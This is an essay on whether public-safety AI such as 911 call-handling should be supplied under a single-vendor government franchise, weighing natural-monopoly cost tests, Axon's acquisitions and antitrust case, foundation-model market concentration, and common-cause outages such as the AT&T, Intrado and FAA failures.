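# Single-Vendor Government Franchises for Safety-Critical AI

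## What a single-vendor franchise for public-safety AI would be

A franchise is an exclusive right that a government grants to supply a service in a set area for a set term, under stated duties. Cities and states have long used franchises for water, gas, electricity and telephones. The company must serve everyone in its territory, at prices and to a standard that a public body controls. Governments could use the same arrangement for AI in public safety. For example, a region that wants AI to help answer emergency calls could choose one firm, give it the exclusive right to serve the whole region for perhaps ten years, and regulate it much as it would a water company.

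The public body that needs the service (the authority) has two other ways to get it. It can buy from several vendors, dividing the work among them by district or keeping one in reserve behind another. Or it can own and operate the service with its own staff, even if it buys some of the parts, which is called public provision. The usual economic case for a franchise is that the service is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it at lower total cost than two or more could, but this may not be true of AI.

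A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people before anyone has time to correct it. In air traffic control, software that predicts when two flight paths will converge gives the controller minutes of warning at best, and there is almost no backup if it misses one. Military decision-support software sorts sensor data and proposes targets, and an error can lead it to propose the wrong building to an officer who has little time to check. In emergency dispatch, a misheard street name can send the ambulance to the wrong address. The data centres, networks and AI models that these tools depend on are also safety-critical, because the tools stop working when they fail.

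Reliance also grows with use. In its first month, a translation tool is a convenience that call takers can ignore. Once the emergency centre has let its contract with human interpreters lapse, call takers depend on the tool to get help to people whose language they don't speak.

### What the AI does in an emergency call

In the United States, trained staff answer 911 calls at centres called public safety answering points. Call-handling software receives each call, passes it to a free call taker and displays the caller's location. Most of the AI now on sale runs beside that software. Axon, the American company best known for Taser stun guns and police body cameras, sells some of it. Its annual report for 2025 (Axon, 2026) describes cloud applications that work alongside a centre's existing system and offer triage, transcription, translation, call summaries and post-call analysis, as well as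 text, live video and better location data from the caller's phone.

Products differ, but in a typical call, a speech model transcribes the caller's words onto the call taker's screen as the caller talks. If the caller speaks another language, the software translates. A triage function searches the live transcript for signs of what has happened and how urgent it is. The caller may also send a photograph or open a video link. The call taker decides on an incident type and address and enters them in the computer-aided dispatch system, which tracks available crews, and a dispatcher sends one. The AI also writes a short summary so that the crew doesn't have to read a transcript on the way. Afterwards, supervisors use the analytics to review how staff handled the call.

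A wrong word in the transcript can cause errors in the translation, the triage and the summary. The call taker, who heard the caller, may catch the mistake, but the ambulance crew has only the summary. Axon warns investors that delays or failures in its AI, in other companies' AI that it uses, or in the infrastructure could cause errors in its products, and that poorly tested deployments could lead to physical harm. The warning shows that Axon depends on suppliers the authority may never have dealt with. It doesn't show how often failures happen, because companies write such warnings to protect themselves in court.

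### Four layers, chosen separately

Those suppliers occupy different layers of the system. The bottom layer is computing and network, the servers that run the software and the lines that carry calls to it. The second is the base model, the general-purpose AI model on which a public-safety application is built. The third is the application, with its links to maps, dispatch and records. The top layer is the human operators who take calls and send crews.

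A police department that signs with Axon gets one vendor at the application layer and, through it, other firms' products at the two layers below, cloud hosting and the base model. Axon buys its cloud hosting under a six-year agreement that began in July 2022 and commits it to spend $425 million. It does not treat the base model as its advantage, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, told shareholders that "everyone has access to frontier models". Draft One, the Axon product that writes a first draft of a police report from body-camera audio, uses a variant of ChatGPT, according to Covering Companies, a journalism site of the City University of New York.

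An authority can make a different choice at each layer.

| Layer | Franchise | Several vendors | Public provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and network | One company hosts every centre on regulated terms | Two clouds, each able to carry the full load | Government data centres and lines |
| Base model | One AI developer supplies every agency | The application can switch between developers' models | The authority runs a downloadable model on machines it controls |
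| Public-safety application | One firm supplies the call software for the whole area | Districts use different products, or a second product stands ready | Government engineers build and maintain it |
| Human operators | One firm employs the call takers | Different firms staff different districts | Call takers are public employees |

Three options at each of four layers make 81 combinations. Many make little sense, but some of the mixed ones are ordinary, such as publicly employed call takers, one franchised application and two competing clouds. The choices also affect each other. A vendor with sole control of the application will also pick the base model unless the contract reserves that decision. If an authority buys two rival applications, both may run on the same base model, and a single fault could then disable both (a common-cause failure).

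### A monopoly that nobody granted

A single vendor can also come to dominate an area without a franchise. For example, a police department might buy cameras, then storage for the footage, then software that works well with both, and its neighbours might do the same. Each purchase may be sensible, but after some years one firm supplies most of the area, although no legislature debated the arrangement and no regulator set a price. The vendor has no duty to serve a small rural department on the same terms as a city, and nobody has agreed on how to hand the service over if the vendor fails. Contracts for the different products may renew on different dates, so a rival may never be able to bid for the whole system at once.

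Axon has been assembling such a system. On October 1, 2025, it bought the 99.2% of Prepared that it did not already own, for about $728 million. Prepared makes AI tools that run alongside a centre's existing call software. In February 2026, Axon completed its purchase of Carbyne, whose product handles the call itself, at a base price of $625 million. Hundreds of emergency centres around the world were using Carbyne's product when Axon announced the deal, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Acquire Carbyne, Advancing Its 'Axon 911' Vision* (2025). The two purchases, about $1.35 billion in total, extended Axon's business from equipment used on the street to call-centre software. Axon sells the combination as Axon 911 and is connecting it to its drones, body cameras, evidence storage and report writing, so that one company's products can be used at every stage from the emergency call to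 the court case.

Axon's pricing shows how a department can become more dependent on the company. Covering Companies found that the earliest version of Axon's bundle, with a Taser, a body camera and evidence storage, cost $99 per user a month, while the top tier with the AI add-on costs $549. For a department of 100 officers, that is about $119,000 a year versus $659,000. The more expensive bundle contains far more, so the higher price is not evidence of overcharging, but a department that bought it would have to move much more of its work if it ever left Axon. Michael James Latimore, a stock analyst quoted in the same article, said that departments buy each new product and "get entrenched".

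Smith wants Axon to become "the partner our customers cannot imagine operating without". In its August 2026 shareholder letter, Axon (2026) reported that more than 80% of its customers use at least one product combining hardware and software, and that existing customers were paying 26% more for subscriptions and support than a year earlier. Its quarterly filing (Axon, 2026) reported about $9.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver at the end of March 2026, with only 20% to 25% expected within a year and most of the rest over the following ten years. Some of these contracts have cancellation clauses, and some depend on yearly budgets. A city may therefore be contractually free to leave but find the cost of moving prohibitive, which economists call lock-in.

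Customers do benefit from the bundle. In its letter to shareholders, Axon cites the police in Brookhaven, who linked drones, cameras and live video and reported an average drone response time of 53 seconds, with 10% of calls cleared without sending an officer. These figures come from the vendor and lack a comparison city. Still, the claim that connected tools save time is plausible, and it explains why departments keep adding to the bundle.

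Exclusive rights exist in this market, but companies grant them to each other. In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). An authority awarding a franchise would have asked for something in return for that exclusivity.

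Axon is far from a monopoly in emergency-call software. It names CentralSquare, Hexagon, Intrado, Motorola Solutions, RapidSOS, Versaterm and Zetron among its competitors, and it signed its first customer for the full Axon 911 package only in the second quarter of 2026. It appears closer to a monopoly in body cameras, though reliable market-share figures are scarce. The court opinion in *In re Axon* (2025) describes Axon as the dominant American maker of body-camera systems in May 2018, when it bought VieVu, its "#2" competitor. That description is still an allegation, because the opinion ruled on a motion to dismiss, for which a judge takes the plaintiffs' account as true.

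The plaintiffs, three local governments including Baltimore, accuse Axon of buying VieVu to monopolize the market. Axon denies this and calls VieVu an insolvent competitor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, had also challenged the purchase but dropped its complaint in October 2023 without imposing any conditions. In January 2025 Judge Robert Kirsch dismissed the local governments' Taser claims. MLex's *Axon, Safariland get US antitrust claims trimmed in case over tasers* (2025) reported that he also dismissed their request for a court order against Axon, because they had shown no actual or imminent plans to buy its cameras. The body-camera monopoly claim survived, and by May 2025 the plaintiffs were trying again to make Axon sell VieVu, according to Law360's *Township of Howell, Monmouth County, New Jersey v. Axon Enterprise, Inc*.

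Techdirt's *Three Cities Sue Axon; Claim It Has A Monopoly On Body Cams* doubts the cities' monopoly theory, since Motorola, Panasonic and Utility also sell body cameras. It complains that only Axon cameras work with Axon's software, but considers that a common business tactic. (Axon describes its software as open to other makers' devices.) The suit was still pending in early 2026, nearly eight years after the purchase. An authority that lets a sole vendor emerge and relies on antitrust law to discipline it later should expect a similar delay.

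### Franchises, utilities and AI

As of December 2026, no government is widely known to have granted a formal franchise for AI, in public safety or any other field, though a small local concession could exist. The closest parallels are long single-company contracts for emergency communications networks, such as FirstNet in the United States and Airwave in Britain.

Several writers want governments to treat parts of the AI industry as utilities. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) describe utilities as "essentially legal monopolies that operate under government oversight". They want state utility commissions to require open pricing, equal treatment and interoperability in cloud computing, where three companies hold nearly two-thirds of the world market. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* extends the comparison with electricity to the AI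 models themselves. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued against such treatment for social media in 2012, saying that calling a leading firm a utility can turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. That worry seems stronger for AI, where the leading model changes often. It applies less to the proposal from Nie and colleagues, which would put duties on the existing cloud companies without giving any of them exclusive rights. They also concede that state attempts to classify search engines and social media as common carriers, a related legal category, have faced difficulty in court because those services are tailored to each user. The same objection might apply to a dispatch application customized for every centre, though not to plain computing power.

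### An illustrative region

A hypothetical region of 4 million people, described here with illustrative figures, shows the scale of the choice. Its emergency centres receive 2 million calls a year, or about 5,500 a day. That is one every 16 seconds, so an hour's outage would affect about 230 calls on average. If the AI put a wrong address into one call summary in a thousand, and nobody caught the errors, crews would receive 2,000 wrong addresses a year, more than five a day.

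Suppose also that the region has twenty local centres and that each buys its own software. Six already use one company's cameras and choose its call software because the two connect. Eight neighbouring centres want to share video and incident records with them, so they choose the same software at their next renewals. The company now handles 14 of the 20 centres, or about 1.4 million calls a year if the centres are of equal size. The regional government has granted the company no rights and has no agreement with it on price, outages or what happens when it leaves.

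## Testing whether one vendor would cost less than several

A service passes the formal test for a natural monopoly only if one vendor would be cheaper than two or more, however they divided the work. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. Let C(q) be the lowest yearly cost at which a vendor can handle q emergency calls, and let Q be the region's yearly total. One vendor is cheapest if

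C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more vendors. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the condition for two firms, and it extends to any number.

If average cost keeps falling all the way up to the full volume, one vendor must be cheapest. This test is useful because nobody can check every possible division of the work. Suppose a vendor handling all 2 million of a region's calls spends $5 on each, or $10m in total. If average cost falls throughout, any vendor with fewer calls spends more than $5 on each, so two or more vendors sharing the 2 million calls spend more than $10m between them.

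If average cost falls as output grows, one vendor will cost less than several, but one vendor can also cost less when average cost is rising. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* credits this result to the economists Baumol, Panzar and Willig. Suppose a vendor has $6m of fixed cost a year and spends $2 a call on the first 1.6 million calls, but must buy extra capacity at $8 a call beyond that. Its average cost falls to $5.75 at 1.6 million calls, then rises to $6.20 at 2 million. It can still handle all of the region's 2 million calls for $12.4m, while two vendors would cost at least $16m because the second would add another $6m of fixed cost. A bidder's rising unit costs therefore don't show that an authority would save money by dividing the work.

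Falling average costs are enough to show that one vendor would cost less than several only when there is a single product. A vendor that sells transcription, translation and triage might have falling costs in each and still save nothing by making all three. It also needs economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make the products together for less than specialists could make them separately. The authority therefore has to consider splitting the work by task as well as by district when it compares costs.

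### The premium for a second vendor

Suppose a vendor builds its own AI model for the illustrative region of 4 million people. Its fixed cost is $30m a year, and each of the 2 million calls costs another $2 in computing and support. If vendors instead rent a base model from an AI developer, and the $2 includes the rent, the remaining fixed cost is local. It comes to $6m a year for certifying the software, connecting it to maps and dispatch systems, and training staff.

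| | Fixed cost per vendor | One vendor | Two vendors | Yearly premium for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor builds its own model | $30m | $34m | $64m | $30m |
| Each vendor rents a model | $6m | $10m | $16m | $6m |

One vendor is cheaper in both cases, and always will be if every vendor has the same fixed cost F and the same constant cost c per call. Together, n vendors handling Q calls cost nF + cQ, so each additional vendor adds F, whatever its share of the calls. An authority that considers only which arrangement is cheaper will therefore always pick a single vendor, even when the saving is trivial.

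The size of the premium is more useful. A second vendor would nearly double the region's bill if it added $30m, but at $6m it would add $3 a call, or $1.50 per inhabitant a year, which the authority can weigh against the outages a second vendor would prevent. A backup vendor that normally handles no calls would also cost $6m. If both vendors' software had to process every call, the region would pay another $4m for the duplicate computing.

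The premium for a second vendor also depends on how the authority divides the work. A vendor bears some local costs, such as training call takers, only for the centres it serves. Suppose that these make up $4m of the $6m, at $200,000 for each of twenty centres, and that the other $2m pays for things every vendor needs, such as certification and a support desk. Two vendors with ten centres each would then cost $12m, a premium of only $2m. The premium is the full $6m when both vendors must be ready to work in every centre.

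These figures are the vendors' costs, which may differ from the prices the authority would pay. If a sole vendor charged $16m for a service that cost it $10m, a markup of 60%, the region would save nothing compared with hiring two vendors that charged only their costs. Two vendors might also charge more than their costs, though each would risk losing districts to the other. A regulator can limit a sole vendor's price, but with a cost advantage of only $6m, a limit set too high could erase the savings.

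### One layer at a time

The table treats everything the vendor supplies as one product. McNish argues in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* that the test should apply to an asset or a service, not a firm. The first electricity and telephone companies did everything themselves, and regulators later came to believe that only some of those functions were natural monopolies. McNish's modern example is Google. Search engines can compete on how they rank and present results, but they all need an index of the web, which is expensive to build and much the same whoever builds it. Google's index covers about 45 billion pages, while Microsoft's covers about 7 billion and reportedly cost $4.5 billion.

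In public-safety AI, the line that carries calls into a centre is the closest thing to a traditional utility, because a second trench and cable cost about as much as the first and carry the same calls. Servers are different. A region with one call every 16 seconds needs only a small fraction of a large cloud company's capacity and can rent it from two companies, paying mostly for what it uses. The cloud and chip markets are concentrated, and Goldstein and Salib, who consider the market for AI models competitive, accept that these two are much less so. But high prices for chips and servers raise the bill under any arrangement, and don't by themselves make a second vendor worse value.

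The region's $6m arises in the application. McNish points out that almost all software passes the bare cost test, because it is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy. But a single regulated maker would be a poor fit for video games, because players like variety, so McNish adds the condition that the products must differ little from one another. Call-handling tools differ less than games do, but probably enough to matter. A city whose residents speak a hundred languages needs good translation, while a mountain rescue service may care more about locating the caller.

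The cost of human operators is the weakest argument for a monopoly. Total pay rises roughly with the number of calls, so adding a second employer duplicates little besides some management. One large pool of call takers needs fewer idle staff than two small ones, but separate centres can get most of that benefit by passing calls to each other when they are busy.

Dividing a service into layers also adds costs. McNish writes that forced interconnection made telephone service better and cheaper, but that on the electricity grid it led to periodic coordination crises and no noticeable improvement. If one firm's software transcribes emergency calls and another firm's triages them, somebody has to find out which one failed when an ambulance goes to the wrong street. The authority should add the cost of that work to the price of separate vendors.

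### Are base models natural monopolies?

Scholars disagree about base models, which have by far the largest fixed costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Training GPT-4, then the leading model, had cost an estimated $100m or more, while answering one more question cost very little. A developer could also sell the same model for many purposes, from planning holidays to checking code, and newcomers struggled to get enough chips, data and engineers. They wrote that a single producer would in principle be efficient, because several firms training large models for the same tasks duplicate the cost, but that it would in practice have a great deal of market power. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

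OpenAI then had a clear lead, which it soon lost. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the two economists' revision of their paper, counted 16 laboratories whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months, and the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. xAI, one of the leaders, had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding.

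*Concentrating Intelligence* still warns of monopoly. Spending on computing for a frontier model had been growing about threefold a year, and as that spending rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The paper calls this "a growing force towards natural monopoly", offset by the growth of the market. It also describes a mechanism peculiar to AI, in which a laboratory with the best internal model may use it to build the next one faster, and its lead could grow until nobody can catch up.

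*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, gives criteria for deciding whether one vendor would cost less than several. They are similar products, economies of scale and scope, sunk costs (money a firm can't recover if it leaves the market) and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. The paper classes research, training data and the purchase of computing power as fixed costs. It classes the computing that answers users' questions as a variable cost, and a less significant one.

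Goldstein and Salib think that running models now costs more than training them. They estimate that training cost about $100 million for GPT-4 and perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5, against something like $5 billion to run the models for OpenAI's users and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. An investment of $1 billion doesn't keep rivals out of a market that size. The figures are rough, and the comparison leaves out much of what developers spend. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money and attribute the losses mainly to research, development and growth. Research is a fixed cost in the RAND classification, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for it. The true ratio of fixed to running costs must therefore be higher than theirs, though probably not high enough to leave room for only one firm.

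Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that imitating an existing model costs little. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model well ahead of GPT-4 for just over $5m. Critics pointed out that this figure excludes the research behind the model, but other firms could then repeat the training for a similar sum. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They imagine a 19th-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell that fast. A second line would still be wasteful in a sense, but within a few years the waste would be too small to matter.

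Both camps accept that training two models costs more than training one, but they disagree about how large the waste is and whether competition is worth it. Much of this disagreement goes away once the buyer specifies which model it needs. If a model costs $100m to train and costs halve every eight months, a developer could match it two years later for about $12.5m, so that market is easy to enter. A developer who wanted to lead the field by then would spend about $900m if frontier spending triples every year, so entering that market gets harder over time.

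The standard for transcribing a call, translating it and writing a summary for the ambulance crew is fairly stable. Once a model does these tasks well enough, emergency dispatch gains little from having the best model available. Defence may gain more, since an adversary's systems keep improving, so Korinek and Vipra's warnings are more relevant there.

User data could in theory help one developer get further ahead of the rest, but neither side gives this much weight. Vipra and Korinek considered network effects minor in 2023. Goldstein and Salib note that developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, and customers' conversations matter little for this. Recordings of real emergency calls could still help a vendor adapt a model to dispatch work. But the emergency service usually holds these recordings and can offer every bidder the same set on the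 same terms.

### The market in 2026

Few firms build frontier models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders. Application companies paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, triple the 2024 total, and most depend on those three firms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that the industry would become less competitive over time because established companies control computing power, data and routes to customers. Vipra and Korinek predicted roughly the current oligopoly for the most advanced models.

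An oligopoly can still harm an emergency service. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off access to its models for Windsurf, a coding-tool company, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. A dispatch application tied to one developer could lose its base model in the same way. This is a reason to require an application that works with several models and a reason against giving one developer an exclusive right.

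Goldstein and Salib write that the American company Meta, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and others regularly release models that would have led the field six months earlier, and that anyone can download and run them. A leading developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no downloadable model can do yet, and not for long. An authority that takes a year to test and certify its software will be using a model more than six months old anyway.

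Prices have fallen even faster than training costs. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its best public model in January 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. The price fell eightfold in about eight months, while the cost of training a comparable model would only have halved.

Cheaper models don't reduce the extra cost of a second vendor. Assume that half of the region's $2 a call is model rent, and that this rent falls eightfold, from $1 to 12.5 cents. One vendor would then cost $8.25m a year instead of $10m, and two would cost $14.25m instead of $16m. The second vendor would still add $6m, because certification, integration and training would cost the same. That premium would rise from 60% to about 73% of the cost of one vendor. An authority that wants competition therefore has more to gain from common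 technical standards, which make the local work easier to reuse, than from waiting for cheaper AI.

Base models also fall short on the rest of McNish's test. Besides economies of scale and similar products, McNish requires that the asset can be separated from the business around it, that it has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough, and that regulation would serve a compelling social purpose. Developers already rent out their models separately, and emergency response is a compelling purpose. But the lead has changed hands repeatedly since 2023, and no developer has held anything like a monopoly for long enough to justify treating it as a utility. That judgement would have to change if one laboratory's models began to speed up its own research far more than its rivals' models sped up theirs.

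### The figures to demand from bidders

An authority needs more than a single total price from each bidder to run the test. A good approach is to ask every bidder about the three types of cost that Korinek and Vipra distinguish: building a model, adapting it to a use, and operating it.

| Type of cost | What the bidder should disclose | When a second vendor repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the base model | Whether the bidder builds or rents it, how much of the cost it charges to the region, and how many other customers share it | When each vendor builds a model for this region |
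| Adapting the service to the region | Certification, integration, data preparation and training, with regional costs apart from those of each centre | Regional costs always, a centre's costs only if both vendors serve that centre |
| Handling calls | Model rent, computing and support per call, at normal and peak load | Only when both vendors process the same call |

Each bidder should quote for half the region's volume, all of it, one and a half times it, and a quarter of it. These quotes show whether the bidder's average cost is still falling at the region's volume, and the premium for splitting the work. In the rented-model example, bids at cost would be $10m for the whole region and $8m for half, so two half-region contracts would cost $6m more than one contract for the whole region. The authority should also request a separate price for a backup that works in every centre but takes calls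 only when the main vendor fails.

A firm that hopes for a monopoly has reason to overprice the smaller lots. McNish sees the same problem with any owner of an essential asset, who will have plausible reasons why sharing it is expensive and dangerous. Having several bidders makes overpricing riskier, because a firm that inflates its price for half a region may lose to a pair of rivals who didn't. The authority should also have the right to inspect the winning bidder's accounts and its contracts with cloud and model companies, because it doesn't otherwise know the bidder's costs.

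Accounting choices can also change the answer. A vendor that spreads $18m of setup costs over three years reports $6m a year. Over ten years, the same costs come to $1.8m a year, before interest. Bidders should therefore state each one-off cost, when they will pay it and how long the result will last, so that the authority can put all the bids on the same schedule.

Vendors should also say what they could reuse if they lost the contract. Knowledge Problem points out that high fixed costs keep rivals out only when firms can't recover them. A vendor can use rented servers for another customer the next day, but months of work correcting one region's street data have little value elsewhere. If the authority pays for that work and owns the result, the next vendor won't have to repeat it, and the premium falls.

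The bids leave out some of the costs of using two vendors. The authority has to manage two contracts instead of one, train supervisors on two systems and investigate errors that cross between them. It should estimate these costs itself and add them to the $16m, or two vendors will look cheaper than they are.

The contract should require the vendor to supply new cost figures well before each renewal, because a single vendor's cost advantage may not last. Railways had large cost advantages in the late 1800s but lost much of them to lorries from the 1920s. Goldstein and Salib quote an economics textbook's complaint that regulation often fails to "disappear" when the natural monopoly does.

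## Estimating how often vendors fail together

A second vendor that is ready to work in every centre adds $6m a year to the illustrative region's costs. In return, the region has a backup when the first vendor's system is down. The backup helps only if it is still running at those times, so the authority needs to estimate how often the two systems will fail together.

Suppose that each vendor's system is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, and that either one can carry the region's full load. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.0025% of the time (0.5% of 0.5%), or 13 minutes a year.

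Real systems share some of their faults. Both vendors might install the same faulty security update on the same night, or a digger might cut a cable that both of them use. Engineers measure such common-cause failures with the beta factor (β), which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for the safety analysis of nuclear reactors. It is the share of one system's failures, counted here in hours, that also disable its backup. If each system is down for a fraction u of the time, both are down for roughly

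βu + ((1 − β)u)²

The first term covers the shared faults, and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap. With a β of 10%, the shared faults last 4.4 hours a year and the overlaps 11 minutes, so the region has no working system for about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times as long as if the vendors failed independently. A third vendor would cost another $6m and, if the shared faults disabled it too, could help only during the 11 minutes of overlap.

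The second vendor still removes about 39 of the 44 hours, at about $153,000 per hour of outage avoided. That cost rises to $275,000 if β is 50%. It rises much more, to $1.5m, if each vendor is down for 4.4 hours a year instead of 44, because the same $6m then prevents less than four hours of outage.

These figures assume that the backup takes over instantly. If the 44 hours are spread over twenty outages and staff need ten minutes to switch over each time, the region loses about three more hours a year.

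### When manual working is good enough

An hour's outage affects about 230 calls, so the region pays about $670 for each call that the second vendor protects. Whether that is too much depends on how well call takers can manage without the AI. As long as the phone lines and the dispatch system still work, they can ask the usual questions, type in the address and phone an interpreter. If that works nearly as well as the software, an outage only causes some delay, and $670 a call is a poor use of public money.

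Suppose the authority would pay $10m to prevent one death, which is close to the values that US federal agencies use. The 39 hours cover about 9,000 calls. If one in 5,000 of those calls would end in a death that the AI could have prevented, the second vendor saves 1.8 lives a year, worth $18m, for a cost of $6m. If call takers work well enough without the AI to cut that rate to one in 50,000, the benefit is only $1.8m. The second vendor breaks even at about one such death in 15,000 calls. The authority can get some idea of its own rate by switching the AI off in drills and timing the call takers.

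Manual working shares fewer faults with the first vendor's software than a second vendor's software would, so spending $1m a year on drills and an interpreters' contract might do more good than spending $6m on another vendor. But manual skills fade, and call takers who have relied on a tool for five years will be slower without it than call takers were when it was introduced. Outages are also more likely during surges in emergency calls, when manual working is slowest, because a storm that floods a data centre also prompts more calls.

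### Vendors that share a cloud or a base model

Two vendors competing for the same contract can rent their servers from the same company. To see how this affects β, suppose that each vendor's 44 hours of downtime consist of 4 hours of faults in the lines to the emergency centres, 10 hours in the cloud, 10 hours in the base model and 20 hours in its own application.

| What the two vendors share | β | Both down, hours a year | Cost per hour of outage avoided |
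|---|---|---|---|
| Lines only | 9% | 4.2 | $151,000 |
| Lines and cloud | 32% | 14.1 | $201,000 |
| Lines, cloud and base model | 55% | 24.0 | $301,000 |

The authority pays $6m in every row, but in the last row it gets half as much protection as in the first.

Two dispatch products that share a base model could fail together if the developer's servers go down, or if the developer retires the version both vendors tested or releases an update that handles addresses worse. The developer may also refuse service, as Anthropic did to Windsurf, and both products could then lose their base model on the same day.

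Shared capacity is harder to spot. When the first vendor's cloud fails, the second vendor has to handle all of the region's calls. If the failed cloud's other customers also move to the second vendor's cloud, that cloud may run short of servers.

A vendor that can switch between two clouds and two developers' models reduces its own downtime as well as its β. But it has to test both models thoroughly, since a prompt that works well with one may produce poor summaries with the other. The authority also has to know what each vendor depends on, including its suppliers' suppliers.

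### Backups that failed with the main system

Common-cause failures have occurred in telephone networks for decades. In January 1990, AT&T's US long-distance network had 114 large switches and could route calls around any that failed. AT&T had installed the same new software throughout the network the month before. On January 15, a switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault. When it came back, its messages triggered a bug in the software of neighbouring switches, which also reset themselves, and their recovery messages triggered the bug in others. Roughly half of the calls on the network failed for about nine hours.

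AT&T's 114 switches all contained the same bug, so having many of them gave no protection. MCI's and Sprint's networks kept working, and some AT&T customers got through by dialling a rival's access code. This is the best case for a second vendor, because the rivals had their own equipment, software and staff.

The multistate 911 outage of April 2014 affected several phone companies at once because they shared a subcontractor. Intrado, which Axon now lists among its competitors, routed emergency calls for companies including CenturyLink and Verizon. A software counter at its routing centre in Colorado reached a preset limit, and the software stopped assigning the identifiers it needed to pass calls on. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, found that more than 6,600 calls failed to reach 81 emergency centres in seven states over about six hours. Intrado had a second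 routing centre in Miami that was working and had enough capacity to take the calls. Calls were not switched to Miami because the switch depended on a failure detector in the Colorado system, which did not recognize the failure.

In September 2025, both data paths to an air traffic control centre in Dallas failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights to and from the city's two main airports for about five hours. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA blamed repeated failures in a data service from the phone company Frontier, and said its network contractor, L3Harris, had failed to make sure the backups worked. American Airlines' chief operating officer, David Seymour, told staff that two cut fibre cables had affected the primary and the secondary path. American cancelled more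 than 530 flights that day. Seymour described the FAA's other way of releasing flights from their gates as extremely slow, which shows the risk of relying on a manual fallback without first timing it.

### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

Fourteen months later, a fault in the same contractor's network stopped departures across the United States. L3Harris owns and operates the network, which connects more than 4,400 facilities, according to its *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)*. On November 13, 2026, an L3Harris technician was installing a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper lines to fibre. According to the FAA's account, reported by Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds then overloaded older equipment.

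Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reported that the trouble affected both primary and backup lines. Flights did not resume for more than four hours. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reported disruption to more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers. If the delay cost each passenger just $100, the loss was $150m, or more than $30m an hour. Air traffic control can safely fall back on keeping aircraft on the ground, but doing so is so expensive that a backup can be worth buying even if it saves no lives.

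The companies and officials involved disagree about the cause. In a statement on November 30, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre had made worse. It has asked the manufacturer for a software change. The new device is made by Juniper, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise owns. *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's chief executive, Antonio Neri, had said the week before that statement that the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary multicasting feature (which sends one message to many recipients) switched on.

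Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a House committee a third explanation on December 1, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). He said a first attempt to install the device had failed on October 21. When the technician returned, an unnoticed fault in the main fibre line kept the router from being set up properly. The technician forced the change through anyway, causing "a cascading event on a backup copper line".

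Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee the next day that the equipment was not defective. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Duffy blamed L3Harris for misconfiguring the router and monitoring the network poorly. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had brought down the network when 68 earlier ones had caused no trouble. *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Duffy's explanation differed from Bedford's.

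Duffy also conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. The department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over its logs.

Each party has a reason to blame another, and the inspector general has not yet reported. The accounts may also be compatible, since the failure could have required a wrongly configured device, a faulty line and older routers that couldn't handle the flood. One misconfigured piece of equipment was also enough to start AT&T's national outage in February 2024.

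If L3Harris is right, mixing equipment from different makers was part of the cause, because devices that each worked alone failed in combination. This complicates the usual advice to diversify. Two dispatch vendors' systems would also need to be connected, because without current data on open incidents and busy crews, the backup will send a second ambulance to a call that already has one. A flood of faulty messages could cross that connection, as one crossed the FAA's network.

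If faults in the connection disable both vendors for four hours a year, the second vendor avoids 35 hours of outage instead of 39, and the cost per hour avoided rises from $153,000 to $170,000. That increase is tolerable, but if the connection caused more than 39 hours of joint outage a year, the region would be better off with one vendor.

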